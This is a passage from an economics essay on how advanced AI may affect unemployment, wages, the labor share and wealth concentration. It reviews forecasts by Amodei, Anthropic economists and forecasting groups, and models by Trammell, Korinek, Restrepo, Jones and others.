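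About 30 percent of respondents said that AI saves no time even on tasks that suit it, while 49 percent said that it at least halves the time they take. Around 10 percent held views that match the extreme scenario.

### Amodei's warning and how it has fared

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the best-known forecast of AI job losses in May 2025, more than a year before his company's economists published their scenarios. He told the news site Axios that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10 to 20 percent within one to five years. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar bloodbath*, describes how his position has changed since then:

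- In January 2026, Amodei called AI a "general labor substitute for humans" and warned of a lasting underclass of people who were unemployed or very poorly paid.
- In May 2026, he was more optimistic. If AI does 90 percent of a job, he said, people do the other 10 percent and produce about ten times as much.
- In June 2026, he wrote that lasting job loss might be inherent in the technology, and called for government support.

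The more optimistic tone in May has several possible explanations. IT之家's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪：AI可能会造成大规模、长期性的岗位流失* (2026), a Chinese news report, cites a *Business Insider* article that links the industry's more cheerful message to plans to go public. Those plans may explain the industry's change of tone, but not why Amodei returned to his warning a month later.

His 2025 forecast covers May 2026 to May 2030. Unemployment was 4.0 percent in November 2026, so the early part of the forecast has already failed. Reaching 10 percent would require about 10 million more unemployed people. Of his company's three scenarios, only the extreme one reaches his range, near the bottom. News reports can obscure the deadline. In November 2026, Puri (2026) repeated the five-year figure in *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Could Trigger Serious Employment Crisis Within Five Years*, when the original forecast had only three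 and a half years left.

Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics and a co-author of the scenarios, reached a calmer conclusion in July 2026. He wrote that AI had caused no material rise in American unemployment, and that unemployment hadn't risen more among workers whose tasks people often hand over to Claude than among others. He attributed this to AI's uneven abilities, since there is no occupation in the government's database for which Claude can do every task. He didn't expect AI to make unemployment "noticeably higher a year from now."

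McCrory's data don't refute Amodei's forecast for 2030. The three scenarios are nearly identical in mid-2026, and almost all of the divergence between them comes after 2027, so even an economy on the extreme path would have looked normal when McCrory wrote. The Cleveland Fed study also contradicts his comparison of AI-exposed workers with other workers.

### What economists and forecasters expect

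The Forecasting Research Institute asked economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, people with strong forecasting records and the general public about the economy in 2030 and 2050. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) report in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* that the typical respondent in every group expects economic growth of about 2.5 percent a year, half a percentage point above the usual official forecasts.

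Respondents also gave forecasts for three speeds of AI progress. In the rapid case, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030 and matches them on cost and reliability, though firms might not yet use it widely. Economists give this a 14 percent chance, according to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study. Wladawsky-Berger (2026), a technology writer, lists the economists' forecasts for 2030 in this case.

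| 2030 | GDP growth | Unemployment |
|---|---|---|
| Modest scenario | 2.4% | 3.9% |
| Substantial scenario | 5.4% | 4.6% |
| Extreme scenario | 15.4% | 11.9% |
| Economists, if AI progress is rapid | 3.3% | 6% |

The institute's rapid case includes robots, so its AI is more capable than the AI in Anthropic's extreme scenario. Economists nevertheless expect about a fifth as much growth in the rapid case, partly because adoption takes time. In the extreme scenario, use rises from 10 to 60 percent of instances in three and a half years.

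Their forecasts for jobs are much closer to the extreme scenario. They expect the share of adults in the labor force to fall from 62.6 to 59 percent. Together with 6 percent unemployment, this would leave about 55 percent of adults in work, compared with 60 percent in 2025:

(0.59 × 0.94) ÷ (0.626 × 0.96) ≈ 0.92

The share of people in work would fall by about 8 percent, as much as in Anthropic's extreme scenario. Retirement would account for some of this, and the estimate is rough because it combines median answers to separate questions. Even so, economists expect rapid AI progress to bring large job losses and little extra output, so their scenario looks more like a growth problem than Anthropic's does.

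Their forecasts for this share in 2030 are very uncertain. HCAMag's *A.I. could push 10 million Americans out of the work force* reports that the middle 80 percent of them run from 54.7 to 62.3 percent. Karger and colleagues find that experts disagree mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, rather than how soon it will arrive, so better AI won't settle the argument by itself.

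The institute's forecasts of AI progress have proved too slow in at least one case. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the typical expert gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of mathematics' Millennium Prize Problems by 2040. AI helped to prove one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026. Economists might now give the rapid case more than a 14 percent chance, but that alone would add little to their growth forecasts, because they expect only 3.3 percent growth even if it happens.

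Forecasters who expect faster progress have become more confident. The AI Futures Project, whose *AI 2027* scenario describes a rapid takeoff, said in its November 2026 *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Its forecasters give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. If they are right, AI will soon be capable enough for the extreme scenario, but that scenario would also require firms to adopt it within two years.

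Forecasts of total employment are milder. The median forecast on Metaculus's *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub*, where anyone can submit predictions, is for American employment to rise 1 percent by 2027, fall 0.5 percent by 2030 and fall 4 percent by 2035. The forecasters also expect robots to reduce warehouse jobs by 2035 and unemployment among new graduates to nearly double between 2025 and 2035. Acemoglu, who doubts that AI will add much output, told Guggenheim (2026), in *AI & Tech Brief*, that AI is likely to displace 10 percent of jobs within a decade. Briggs expects 9 percent, so the two economists differ far more about growth than about job losses.

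### Signs to look for by 2028

Korinek told Axios, in *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy*, that the next year or two will show how fast AI is improving and spreading, and how much it raises productivity. The formulas in his paper can be used to calculate what each scenario implies for January 2028.

| January 2028 | Mid-2026 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
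| Share of tasks that AI affects | 14% | 16% | 20% | 29% |
| Share of their instances done with AI | 10% | 14% | 19% | 25% |
| Share of all tasks done with AI | 1.4% | 2.2% | 3.9% | 7.5% |
| Cost saving on each instance | 26–36% | 26% | 32% | 45% |
| Total productivity gain so far | 0.25–0.4% | 0.4% | 0.9% | 2.7% |

By then, the extreme scenario should be easy to tell apart from the others, since AI would be doing about five times as much work as in mid-2026. The modest and substantial scenarios would differ by only half a percent in productivity, which ordinary fluctuations could hide. AI use would distinguish them better, since it would be nearly twice as high in the substantial scenario.

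Use is also hard to measure. The 14 percent comes from records of Claude alone, and the 10 percent is a judgment based on the share of firms that use AI at all. Surveys of working time would be more direct. According to *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2030?*, a forecasting page, the Forecasting Research Institute's experts expected generative AI to assist with 4 percent of American work hours in 2025, 8 percent in 2027 and 18 percent in 2030. Assisted hours and tasks done with AI are different measures, so their growth rates are easier to compare than their levels. The forecast implies that use will triple between 2026 and 2030, about as fast as in the modest scenario. If AI assists with well over 8 percent of work hours in 2027, that would suggest faster growth.

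Automation may already be a rising share of AI's work. Korinek and colleagues say that the 90 percent share in the extreme scenario describes a world in which people routinely delegate work to agents. The rapid growth of agents on OpenRouter suggests a move in that direction, though OpenRouter's users aren't typical of office workers.

Monthly government surveys could show how hard displaced workers find it to change occupation. They record how long unemployed knowledge workers search for work and what share find jobs outside knowledge work, which was 19 percent in the 2010s. If searches lengthen while employers outside knowledge work are hiring, the assumptions of the two larger scenarios would look more realistic. Relative pay is another indicator, since by 2030 other workers' pay would have risen about 6 percent relative to knowledge workers' pay in the substantial scenario and about 50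 percent in the extreme one.

The national unemployment rate is a weaker signal, because a recession would raise it in any scenario. If unemployment rose mainly among knowledge workers while builders and nurses got large raises, AI would be a much more likely cause than an ordinary recession.

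## Full automation and the concentration of wealth

In Anthropic's extreme scenario, AI does 30 percent of the tasks people used to do, and nearly all of the extra output goes to owners of capital. If machines could do the other 70 percent too, most people's income would depend on what they own, and most people own little. The main concern would then shift from jobs to the distribution of wealth. Full automation would require capable robots as well as office software, so this argument applies to a later stage than the employment evidence covers.

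### Why more capital has helped workers so far

As long as labor and capital are complements, a growing stock of capital raises wages and lowers its own return. A carpenter gains a lot from a first hammer and almost nothing from a third. Owners of spare hammers have to accept less for them, while a well-equipped carpenter produces more and earns more. The strength of this correction depends on the elasticity of substitution between labor and capital:

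fall in the return relative to the wage ≈ growth in capital per worker ÷ elasticity

Suppose capital per worker grows by 10 percent. If the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor is 0.5, the return on capital falls by about 20 percent relative to the wage, so owners' income falls by roughly 10 percent relative to workers' income. If the elasticity is 2, the return falls by only about 5 percent relative to the wage, and owners' income rises by roughly 5 percent relative to workers' income. If a machine can do anything a person can, the elasticity is infinite, and adding machines no longer lowers the return relative to the wage.

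The economist Thomas Piketty argued in *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) that wealth tends to concentrate from one generation to the next. The rich save more than the poor and earn better returns, and only shocks such as wars or spendthrift heirs interrupt the process. This keeps widening the income gap only if capital's share of income does not shrink as capital accumulates. Piketty thought the share tended to rise, which requires an elasticity of substitution between capital and labor above one.

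In the essay *Capital in the 22nd Century*, the economist Trammell and the podcaster Patel (2025) argue that Piketty was wrong about the past but will probably be right about the future. They cite a review of 2,419 estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor, which found that capital doesn't easily replace labor in the United States. Inventors have also mostly looked for ways to save labor, as one would expect if labor is the scarce input. And if capital could already grow without labor, each advance in technology would have permanently raised the growth rate, but the leading economies have grown at a fairly steady pace.

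Piketty's main evidence was that Britain and France had less capital relative to output in the mid-twentieth century than before or since, and that capital's share of income was also lower. If capital and labor were complements, scarcer capital should have earned a larger share. But both countries regulated capital heavily at the time, and the economist Matthew Rognlie found that excluding housing and properly accounting for depreciation reverses the pattern. Rognlie also attributes much of the later rise in the capital share to housing and to firms charging prices above their costs, according to *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026). Today's record-low labor share is therefore poor evidence that machines have already become substitutes for workers in general.

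Trammell and Patel's prediction depends on full automation arriving. They cite a survey of AI researchers whose median estimate for when machines could do all human work was just after 2100, with a 25 percent chance by 2058. Recent forecasts of AI progress give much earlier dates, but mostly for work done on computers.

### Who would own the machines

Trammell and Patel compare how unequally Americans share income and different kinds of wealth, using the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 (all equal) to 1 (one person has everything).

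| | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|
| US income, before redistribution | 0.42 |
| US wealth | 0.75 |
| US ownership of public companies' shares | over 0.9 |
| Highest national income figure on record (South Africa, 2014) | 0.63 |

If all income came from capital and everyone owned the same mix of assets, the income figure would rise to the wealth figure of 0.75. But poorer households own a different mix. About half of the wealth of the poorest half of Americans is real estate, usually their own home, and an ordinary house in Kansas City would add nothing to an automated economy. Company shares would gain much more value, and about 42 percent of Americans owned none in 2022.

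Trammell and Patel infer the Gini coefficient for shares, which nobody has estimated directly, from 2023 data. The richest 1 percent of households owned 54 percent of public shares that year, the next 9 percent owned 39 percent, the next 40 percent owned 6 percent and the bottom half owned 1 percent. Even if ownership were equal within each group, the coefficient would be 0.9. The Federal Reserve counts shares in workplace retirement plans separately, as pension wealth, so ownership is somewhat less unequal than these figures imply.

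Suppose AI adds $1 trillion to the value of those shares. With about 130 million American households, the average household in the top 1 percent gains about $415,000. The bottom half holds 1.1 percent of the shares, according to the Federal Reserve's *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares* (2026), so its average household gains about $170.

Wealth has already become more concentrated. The top 1 percent hold 32.5 percent of U.S. household wealth, the largest share since the Federal Reserve's records began in 1989, and the bottom half hold 2.3 percent (Beren 2026, *The Top 1% Now Hold 32.5% of U.S. Household Wealth*). The fortunes of the top 0.1 percent have more than doubled since 2019, while those of the rest of the top 1 percent grew by 68 percent (Osmonbekov 2026, *The new K-shaped economy splits the rich from the ultra-rich*).

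Rising share prices explain much of this. Axios reports that shares made up a record 33 percent of household wealth at the end of 2025, after a rally driven by AI. But a share price reflects what investors expect a company to earn, so it can rise before AI has displaced anyone. Share prices can also fall, and the top 1 percent lost about $0.3 trillion in the first quarter of 2026, leaving them with $55.0 trillion, according to the Federal Reserve's *Net Worth Held by the Top 1%* (2026). A stock market crash would make wealth more equal without helping displaced workers.

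### Why the gap could keep widening

Trammell and Patel think inequality would keep rising under full automation because people save different shares of their income and earn different returns. Unequal ownership at the start would not be enough to cause this. If everyone paid the same tax rate, saved the same share of income, earned the same return and suffered no losses of wealth, they expect the income Gini would settle at a high level, perhaps 0.95.

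Suppose one family earns 10 percent a year on its wealth and reinvests nine tenths of that, while another earns 7 percent and reinvests half. Their fortunes grow by 9 and 3.5 percent a year. After 30 years, the first fortune is 13 times its original size and the second less than 3 times, so the ratio between them has grown almost fivefold. Today, the second family also has wages, which rise as capital accumulates, but under full automation wages would be a negligible part of most incomes.

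There is good evidence that the rich save more. Some of the evidence on returns comes from American university endowments, the largest of which earned the highest returns between 1980 and 2010. Piketty argues that large funds earn more because they can afford better managers and have access to more kinds of investment.

Trammell and Patel add that more of the best investments may be closed to small savers. Private firms held 8 percent of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19 percent now. Economists mainly attribute the rise to technology and other assets that outsiders find hard to value. A small investor can't investigate a startup's software, so she offers less for its shares than a large fund that can, and the startup has less reason to go public. This premise is less certain than unequal saving, because public companies own stakes in private ones, as Microsoft does in OpenAI,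 and AI could make startups easier to value or help small savers pool their money.

Automation would also remove some of the ways new fortunes displace old ones. Today a founder with little money can become richer than her investors. If AI systems start the companies, the founder's share would go to whoever owns the systems. Parents now pass on skills and education as well as money, but a child's income would depend almost entirely on inherited wealth, and an heir who spent the family fortune could not earn it back by working.

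### Countries with little capital

For about 75 years, poor countries have on average grown faster than rich ones. They have many workers who produce little for lack of equipment and know-how, so importing both raises output quickly. Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz pointed out in 2021 that this catch-up ends once machines can replace labor. According to *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026), they were warning of a threat to development strategies based on cheap labor. Without catch-up, each country's income per person would stay roughly in proportion to the capital it started with.

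Natural resources would help some countries. American firms are building data centers in the Gulf states because of the oil there. But natural resources account for only about 5 percent of world income, and foreigners own many of the resources in poor countries, including about half of South Africa's.

This claim is about relative income, so a poor country could still become richer in absolute terms if its wages held up and imports became cheaper. Compensating displaced workers is politically harder across borders than within a rich country, because an American government that compensates displaced Americans has no obligation to compensate call center workers in Manila. Any jobs that AI is now bringing those call center workers would disappear once it could handle the calls alone.

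### What happens to wages and the labor share

Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, review the mathematics of full automation. In the simplest case, machines are perfect substitutes for workers:

output = A × K + B × L

Here K is the number of machines, L is the number of workers, and A and B are how much output each machine and each worker adds. Machines can build more machines, so K can grow quickly while L stays the same. Suppose machines produce 40 units of output and workers produce 60. If machine output grows by 20 percent a year, it exceeds 1,500 units after 20 years. Workers still produce and earn 60, which is now less than 4 percent of total output.

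In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), Trammell uses Italy to illustrate the difference between wages and labor's share of output. Italians receive a small part of the world's income, but they earn more by trading with everyone else than they would if they were alone in the world. Likewise, workers could receive a tiny share of output and still earn good wages. Whether they would depends on details that economists know little about. The table gives Trammell and Korinek's results for cases in which technology improves machines but not workers.

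| Machines in production | Labor share | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Close but imperfect substitutes | Falls to zero | Rise rapidly |
| Perfect substitutes | Falls to zero | Stagnate |
| Close but imperfect substitutes, with limited natural resources | Falls to zero | Rise or fall |
| Perfect substitutes, with limited natural resources | Falls to zero | Fall to zero |

Natural resources matter because a growing number of machines has to share the same land and minerals. Each additional machine adds less output, and a worker who does the same job can't earn more than the machine adds. Wages can also fall without a shortage of resources if investors build robots instead of the equipment that human workers use.

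Resource limits would slow growth much less than they would hurt wages. In Trammell and Korinek's model, the long-run growth rate is

growth of output = growth of technology ÷ (1 − capital share)

If technology improves by 1 percent a year and capital receives 33 percent of income, output grows by 1.5 percent a year. If full automation raised capital's share to 95 percent, leaving 5 percent for natural resources and nothing for labor, output would grow by 20 percent a year. Full automation is an extreme distribution problem because output would grow quickly even in the case that is worst for wages.

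Trammell and Korinek acknowledge that AI has not yet had the effects one would expect before full automation. Labor and capital are still complements, growth isn't accelerating, and any rise in the capital share is modest. But they expect full automation eventually, because if machines that do all human work can be built at any price, rising wages will one day make them worth buying.

### Wages at the price of computing power

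Pascual Restrepo, who has advised Anthropic on economics since 2025, derives a more precise prediction about wages in *We Won't be Missed* (2025). He assumes that AI can do every job if it has enough computing power and that computing power keeps growing. Some work, such as producing energy or food, is a bottleneck, meaning that the economy can't keep growing without more of it. Other work, such as arts and crafts, is supplementary, because growth doesn't require more of it.

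Computers eventually do all the bottleneck work, though people may do some of it alongside them. A worker is then worth the computing power she saves:

wage = value of a unit of computing power × units needed to do her work

If the computing power needed for an hour of an accountant's work costs $15, the accountant earns $15 an hour, no matter how rich the economy becomes. Some supplementary jobs may be done only by people, but those jobs pay less than it would cost to automate them, because otherwise firms would automate them.

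The labor share can't exceed human workers' part of the total computing power, counting people at what it would take to replace them. Trammell and Korinek estimate that software as efficient as the human brain would let the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 do the work of about 10 million researchers, and that the stock of chips doubles about every ten months. Matching the world's 8 billion people would take 800 times as many chips:

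800 ≈ 2^9.6, and 9.6 × 10 months ≈ 8 years

This assumes that the brain performs 10^15 calculations a second. Restrepo's range goes up to 10^18, which would add about eight years. The calculation also assumes that chip production keeps doubling and that AI software becomes as capable and efficient as a brain, so the dates are only illustrative.

Restrepo's most reassuring result is that workers as a group earn at least as much as they did before full automation. In the proof, some workers move to a zone without AI, where they produce what they used to. Firms in a competitive economy pay workers what they add to output. If workers added less outside the zone than inside it, moving them there would raise total output, but a competitive economy would already have made any such gain. Total wages therefore can't be lower than before.

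The proof requires labor and computing power to be the only scarce inputs. Workers in the zone would also need land, energy and buildings, and they would have to outbid AI companies for them. Wages fall for this reason in Korinek's model of full automation, which also includes ordinary capital. Restrepo accepts that his argument fails if other inputs are scarce, though he expects the loss to be limited because AI would also expand the supply of land and energy.

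The comparison is also with wages before full automation, rather than with what wages would have been without AI. Workers could earn slightly more than they do now but much less than they would have after decades of ordinary growth. In a version of the model where computers also do scientific research, technology keeps improving and wages keep rising, but output grows faster than wages.

The guarantee covers only the total, so individual workers can still lose. If computing power is the scarce input, firms automate gradually and workers have time to move to other tasks. If software is holding automation back, pay for a skill can drop suddenly when AI learns the last task that requires it. Until then, a few workers with skills that AI can't copy may earn a large premium.

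### Automation and the return on wealth

Inequality can rise through the return on wealth long before full automation. Caselli and Manning's reassuring theorem about wages assumes a fixed return on capital. Moll, Rachel and Restrepo (2022), in *Uneven Growth*, replace this with a model in which fortunes don't last. Each year some families lose or spend all their wealth and start again with only their wages. People who start from nothing will rebuild the capital stock only if the return is high enough:

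return = impatience + p × σ × capital share

Impatience is the minimum return at which people will put off spending, p is the fraction of fortunes that disappears each year, and σ measures how much people dislike uneven spending over time. When automation raises the capital share, net of depreciation, the return rises permanently. Families whose fortunes survive then grow richer faster, and wealth becomes more concentrated at the top.

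Moll and colleagues fed the model the rise in America's capital share from 34.5 percent in 1980 to about 43 percent in 2014. In the model, the return on wealth rises from 6.5 to 7.2 percent a year and output rises by 11 percent, while the average wage ends up 1 percent lower. In a fuller version with risky investments, incomes fall by 5 to 10 percent in the bottom half of the distribution and rise by 55 percent for the top 0.1 percent. The measure of inequality at the very top rises from 0.54 to 0.65, roughly 70 percent of the increase in the actual data. At the higher level, the richest tenth of the top 1 percent receive about 45 percent of that group's income, up from 35 percent.

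They also checked whether returns have actually risen, because interest rates on government bonds have fallen since 1980. But wealthy people own businesses more than bonds, and often borrow to do so. The researchers estimate that the return on investors' wealth rose by 0.5 to 2 percentage points.

The size of these effects is less certain than their direction. Moll and colleagues assume that automation caused the whole fall in the labor share, though they acknowledge that rising markups also contributed. Larger markups would similarly enrich the top, so the model could fit the data even if automation were responsible for only part of the change.

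This evidence supports a mild version of Trammell and Patel's argument better than the full one. The return on wealth rises whenever automation increases the capital share, even if people still do most of the work. But wealth concentration has a limit as long as fortunes keep disappearing, and Trammell and Patel expect fewer to disappear if families use legal trusts or AI to stop heirs from spending them.

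### Does the argument survive its critics?

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) argues that labor's share of income need not fall to zero even if machines can easily replace workers. He accepts that AI may make workers much easier to replace and that capital's share may then rise. But labor's share would vanish only if capital grew without limit, which requires each new machine to always earn more than it costs to own. Savers want a return of perhaps 3 percent a year, and advanced AI hardware may lose 30 percent of its value each year, mostly because better hardware replaces it. A new machine would then have to earn 33 percent of its price each year, no matter how many machines already existed. If returns ever fell below that level, accumulation would stop, perhaps with capital's share at 70 or 80 percent.

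Albrecht is right that Trammell and Patel move too quickly to the extreme case. But his depreciation argument is weaker than it looks, because hardware loses value when the same money buys better hardware, so each dollar saved also adds more computing power. He acknowledges that the outcome depends on which effect is larger. His objection also does not resolve most of the worry about inequality, since a capital share of 75 percent would give most income to shareholders. He separately argues that workers would bear the capital tax that Trammell and Patel propose.

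Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, doubts that the scenario is coherent. In *AI and the Human Condition*, he finds it odd that AI could do everything and still obey human owners under the property laws of 2025. He also asks why it would matter who owned the robots if they could meet everyone's material needs. Thompson expects people to keep wanting things made by other people, which would leave some work for humans.

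The coherence objection makes the scenario less likely, but it offers little reassurance about distribution, because nobody knows who will control the machines if property law collapses. The point about abundance leaves out ownership. Robots that can make enough for everyone still belong to someone, and people with no shares can buy what the robots make only if they have wages or receive transfers. Thompson could be right about living standards if Restrepo is right about wages, or if governments share the gains.

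In *Dos Capital*, Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that Trammell and Patel's conclusion follows from their premises, but he disputes the premises they leave unstated. They assume that people will survive, keep most of the capital, make sensible decisions in a world of smarter machines, and have their property rights respected without limit. Mowshowitz thinks AI systems that could own property would earn the best returns and end up with most of the capital. If they couldn't own property, he expects the property system to work badly.

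These objections apply mainly to the far future that Trammell and Patel describe, in which heirs own galaxies. Over the next few decades, while people and companies still own the machines, inequality will grow if a small minority owns most shares and capital's share of income rises. Mowshowitz also doubts that inequality would matter if everyone were very rich, except that wealth can buy political power. He adds that people who had no capital and whose labor wasn't useful would depend on public or private charity.

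### Bargaining power and tax revenue

Workers can now demand a share of output because little gets produced without them. If the elasticity of substitution between labor and capital is 0.5 and labor's share is 60 percent, output falls by 37.5 percent when half of all workers stop working, and to zero when all of them do. Under Restrepo's formula, output falls only by what those workers earned. With a labor share of 5 percent, a strike by half of the workforce would reduce output by 2.5 percent. Restrepo's title refers to the idea that society would barely notice if people stopped working.

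Strikes would then have little force, and voting might become less effective too. In an influential theory, Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that democracy spread because industry gave economic power to large numbers of workers who could organize. If AI takes away workers' economic power, they may lose political power too. A government with robot soldiers would also need less cooperation from its population to suppress a revolt.

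Trammell and Patel think democracy could survive because people can also have power through their ability to cause damage, for example with engineered viruses. This defense is weak because, as one critic replied beneath their essay, such weapons threaten people much more than they threaten a state that runs on machines. A government might also respond by restricting its citizens' freedom. They argue more convincingly that democratic governments could share out the gains while they still answer to voters. Even in Anthropic's extreme scenario, workers receive 45 percent of income in 2030, so they would still have leverage then, although office workers would have lost much of theirs.

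Governments also depend on workers for tax revenue. Trammell and Patel note that most countries tax dividends and capital gains at lower effective rates than wages, partly because capital moves abroad more easily than people do. When income shifts from wages to capital, governments collect less tax from the same output. The example below assumes tax rates of 30 percent on wages and 15 percent on capital income.

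| Course of the economy | Output | Labor share | Labor income | Tax revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 122 | 60% | 73 | 29 |
| AI, strong growth | 150 | 45% | 68 | 33 |
| AI, weak growth | 125 | 45% | 56 | 27 |

With strong growth, revenue rises by about 3 at current tax rates, but workers lose nearly 6, so the government can't fully compensate them without raising taxes or cutting other spending. With weak growth, revenue falls just as more people need help, so displacement would be both a growth problem and a distribution problem.

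A government that relied on a few AI companies for its revenue would also have less reason to listen to everyone else, much like the mineral-rich states that Autor and Kausik warn about.

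## Reasons human work could stay well paid

Most people might still be able to live on wages, rather than dividends or transfers, even if machines become very capable. Some tasks may keep needing people, computing power may have more valuable uses than replacing them, customers may prefer a person, and competition may turn AI's profits into lower prices. In each case markets would spread the gains without government help. But the average wage, the labor share and the jobs of today's office workers could change in different ways, so a reason to expect one to hold up may not apply to the others.

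### Bottlenecks and the Baumol effect

Suppose a factory worker and a barber both earn $20 an hour, and new machines then raise factory pay to $40. Barbers cut hair no faster than before, but they would leave for the factory unless their pay rose too. Haircuts therefore become more expensive, and if people still want them, barbers receive a larger share of total spending. Economists use the term Baumol effect, after William Baumol, for this rise in pay in work that technology hasn't improved.

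Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, apply the idea to AI. They call the tasks that hold back the rest of the economy weak links, and they set the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.3, lower than the 0.5 in Anthropic's scenarios. They then calculate what would happen if machines did some tasks in unlimited quantities:

output after ÷ output before = (1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

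Here s is the share of spending that went to those tasks and σ is the elasticity. If AI did all cognitive work, which they put at a third of GDP, output would rise by only about 18 percent, because the other two thirds of the economy would produce no more than before.

The same formula gives a rough idea of who would receive the income. The table assumes that displaced office workers don't find other work and that the amount of ordinary capital doesn't change.

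| | Before | After, σ = 0.3 | After, σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 118 | 150 |
| Cognitive workers | 33 | 0 | 0 |
| Other workers | 33 | 59 | 75 |
| Owners of ordinary capital | 33 | 59 | 75 |
| Owners of AI | – | 0 | 0 |

AI's owners earn nothing because nobody pays for something that is available without limit. The remaining workers earn much more than before. Workers as a group, though, earn less than before if σ is 0.3 (59 instead of 67) and more if σ is 0.5. If the displaced people moved into the remaining jobs, they would add output but also hold down pay there.

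Real AI will never be free, but computers have already followed part of this pattern. Their share of American business income rose to 4.3 percent in the dot-com years and has since fallen to 3.0 percent, even though computing power has grown enormously. The value of each computation fell faster than firms found uses for more computing.

The main objection is that machines may become able to do the remaining tasks too. Jones and Tonetti simulate three futures, starting from the pace of automation in American business since 1950.

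| Tasks that machines eventually do | Capital share in the long run | Economic growth |
|---|---|---|
| 97% | Falls to zero | Rises, then drops to the rate at which people improve |
| Nearly all, with a remainder that shrinks toward zero | Stays near 37% | Rises slowly, to 2.5% a year by 2075 |
| All | Rises to 100% | Explodes |

The last 3 percent of tasks determine whether workers end up with all of the income or none of it. Growth is almost the same in all three cases for the next 75 years, so we can't use growth figures to predict which one will happen.

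The wait could be much shorter. If machines everywhere improved as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth would approach 10 percent a year by 2040 and explode before 2060, unless some essential tasks always needed people. In the blog post *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor expects automation to come sooner than Jones does and so predicts growth of at least 30 percent by 2040. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, expects large gains only after machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links. Jones and Tonetti think people will keep doing some tasks for decades, such as helping a patient with dementia through a confused night and rewiring an old building. Their choices are plausible, but few are office work.

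### Comparative advantage

The economist Noah Smith argues in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (Noahpinion) that even if AI became better than people at every task, it couldn't do every task at once. A venture capitalist who types faster than any secretary still hires one, because typing would take time away from making deals. Limited computing power constrains AI in the same way that limited time constrains the investor.

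In Smith's example, one unit of computing power can provide a medical appointment worth $1,000, while a human doctor provides one worth $200. The same unit could do $2,000 of electrical engineering instead. Using it for medicine would produce $1,000 less, so AI does the engineering and the doctor sees the patient. The doctor has a comparative advantage in medicine, meaning she gives up less than the AI does by practicing it.

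The principle determines who does which task but doesn't guarantee good pay. By Restrepo's rule, a worker earns no more than the cost of the computing power she saves. If five human appointments are as good as one from AI, each appointment with the doctor saves a fifth of the computing power AI would use for one.

| Price of a unit of computing power | Cost of matching one human appointment | Most the doctor can earn per appointment |
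|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | $400 | $200 |
| $500 | $100 | $100 |
| $50 | $10 | $10 |

The doctor keeps a comparative advantage in every row, but in the last row she earns less than she would in almost any job she could get today.

Smith replies that cheap computing can't defeat the argument, because more AI makes society richer, and richer people want more of what AI does best, which raises the value of computing power again. This would be true if demand for AI's best uses grew as fast as the supply of chips. The long fall in the share of income going to computers suggests that supply has usually grown faster. But in a conversation with Patel in June 2026, Trammell and the economist Alex Imas discussed a recent exception. Renting an H100, an Nvidia AI chip, cost more than it had three years earlier, despite better chips and far more of them. Patel attributes this to smarter models making each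 chip more useful.

Smith accepts a more serious limit, which is that comparative advantage protects people only if AI is constrained by a resource they don't need themselves. Chips meet that condition, but energy and land don't. Horses kept a comparative advantage in pulling things after the car arrived, yet their numbers collapsed because city land and people's time had better uses. If data centers bid up the price of energy and land far enough, people might no longer earn enough to buy food. Smith expects governments to prevent this, and recommends laws that stop data centers from using too much energy or land.

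Matthew Barnett presses this point in Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, published in January 2025. The essay uses a standard formula for output:

output = A × L^a × K^b × W^c

A is technology, L is labor including AI that can replace it, K is physical capital and W is land. The exponents add up to one, and each equals the share of income that the input receives. Multiplying both L and K by some number changes the wage by that number to the power −c. If land and other natural resources receive 5 percent of income, a thousandfold increase in workers, AI and capital lowers the wage by about 29 percent:

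1,000^(−0.05) ≈ 0.71

Better technology could easily make up for a loss of that size. Wages are at much greater risk if AI multiplies faster than physical capital such as factories and railways. If labor receives 60 percent of income, a tenfold increase in labor with no added capital would cut the wage by about 60 percent. Barnett thinks innovation may outweigh both effects for many years but can't do so forever, because physics limits how far technology can improve. He estimates about a one in three chance that wages will fall below subsistence within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100.

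In *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, the economists Benzell and Fradkin are more hopeful. Benzell gives a 70 percent chance, and Fradkin 80 percent, that average real wages will be higher than today's a century after AI can do all human work. But Benzell doubts that workers in Restrepo's zone without AI would have the resources they need. *Wages under superintelligence* describes how people could lose out even if machines aren't scarce. If AI gets more output from each machine than people do, it can outbid them for the machines, leaving people with only what they can earn with their bare hands.

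These forecasts are guesses about a world nobody has seen, but they agree that comparative advantage can't protect labor's share of income. Benzell sees an over 90 percent chance that this share will fall from 60 percent to perhaps 5 to 20 percent.

### Goods that need a human maker

Customers may also want a person to do the work, however good the machine is. Even a robot that played the piano perfectly could not give a human recital. Benzell gives the example of a Jewish ceremony in which the parents of a firstborn son pay five silver coins to a priest, who arguably has to be human.

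In his Forethought essay, Trammell shows that even a mild preference of this kind could keep the labor share high. He writes the satisfaction of a typical consumer as

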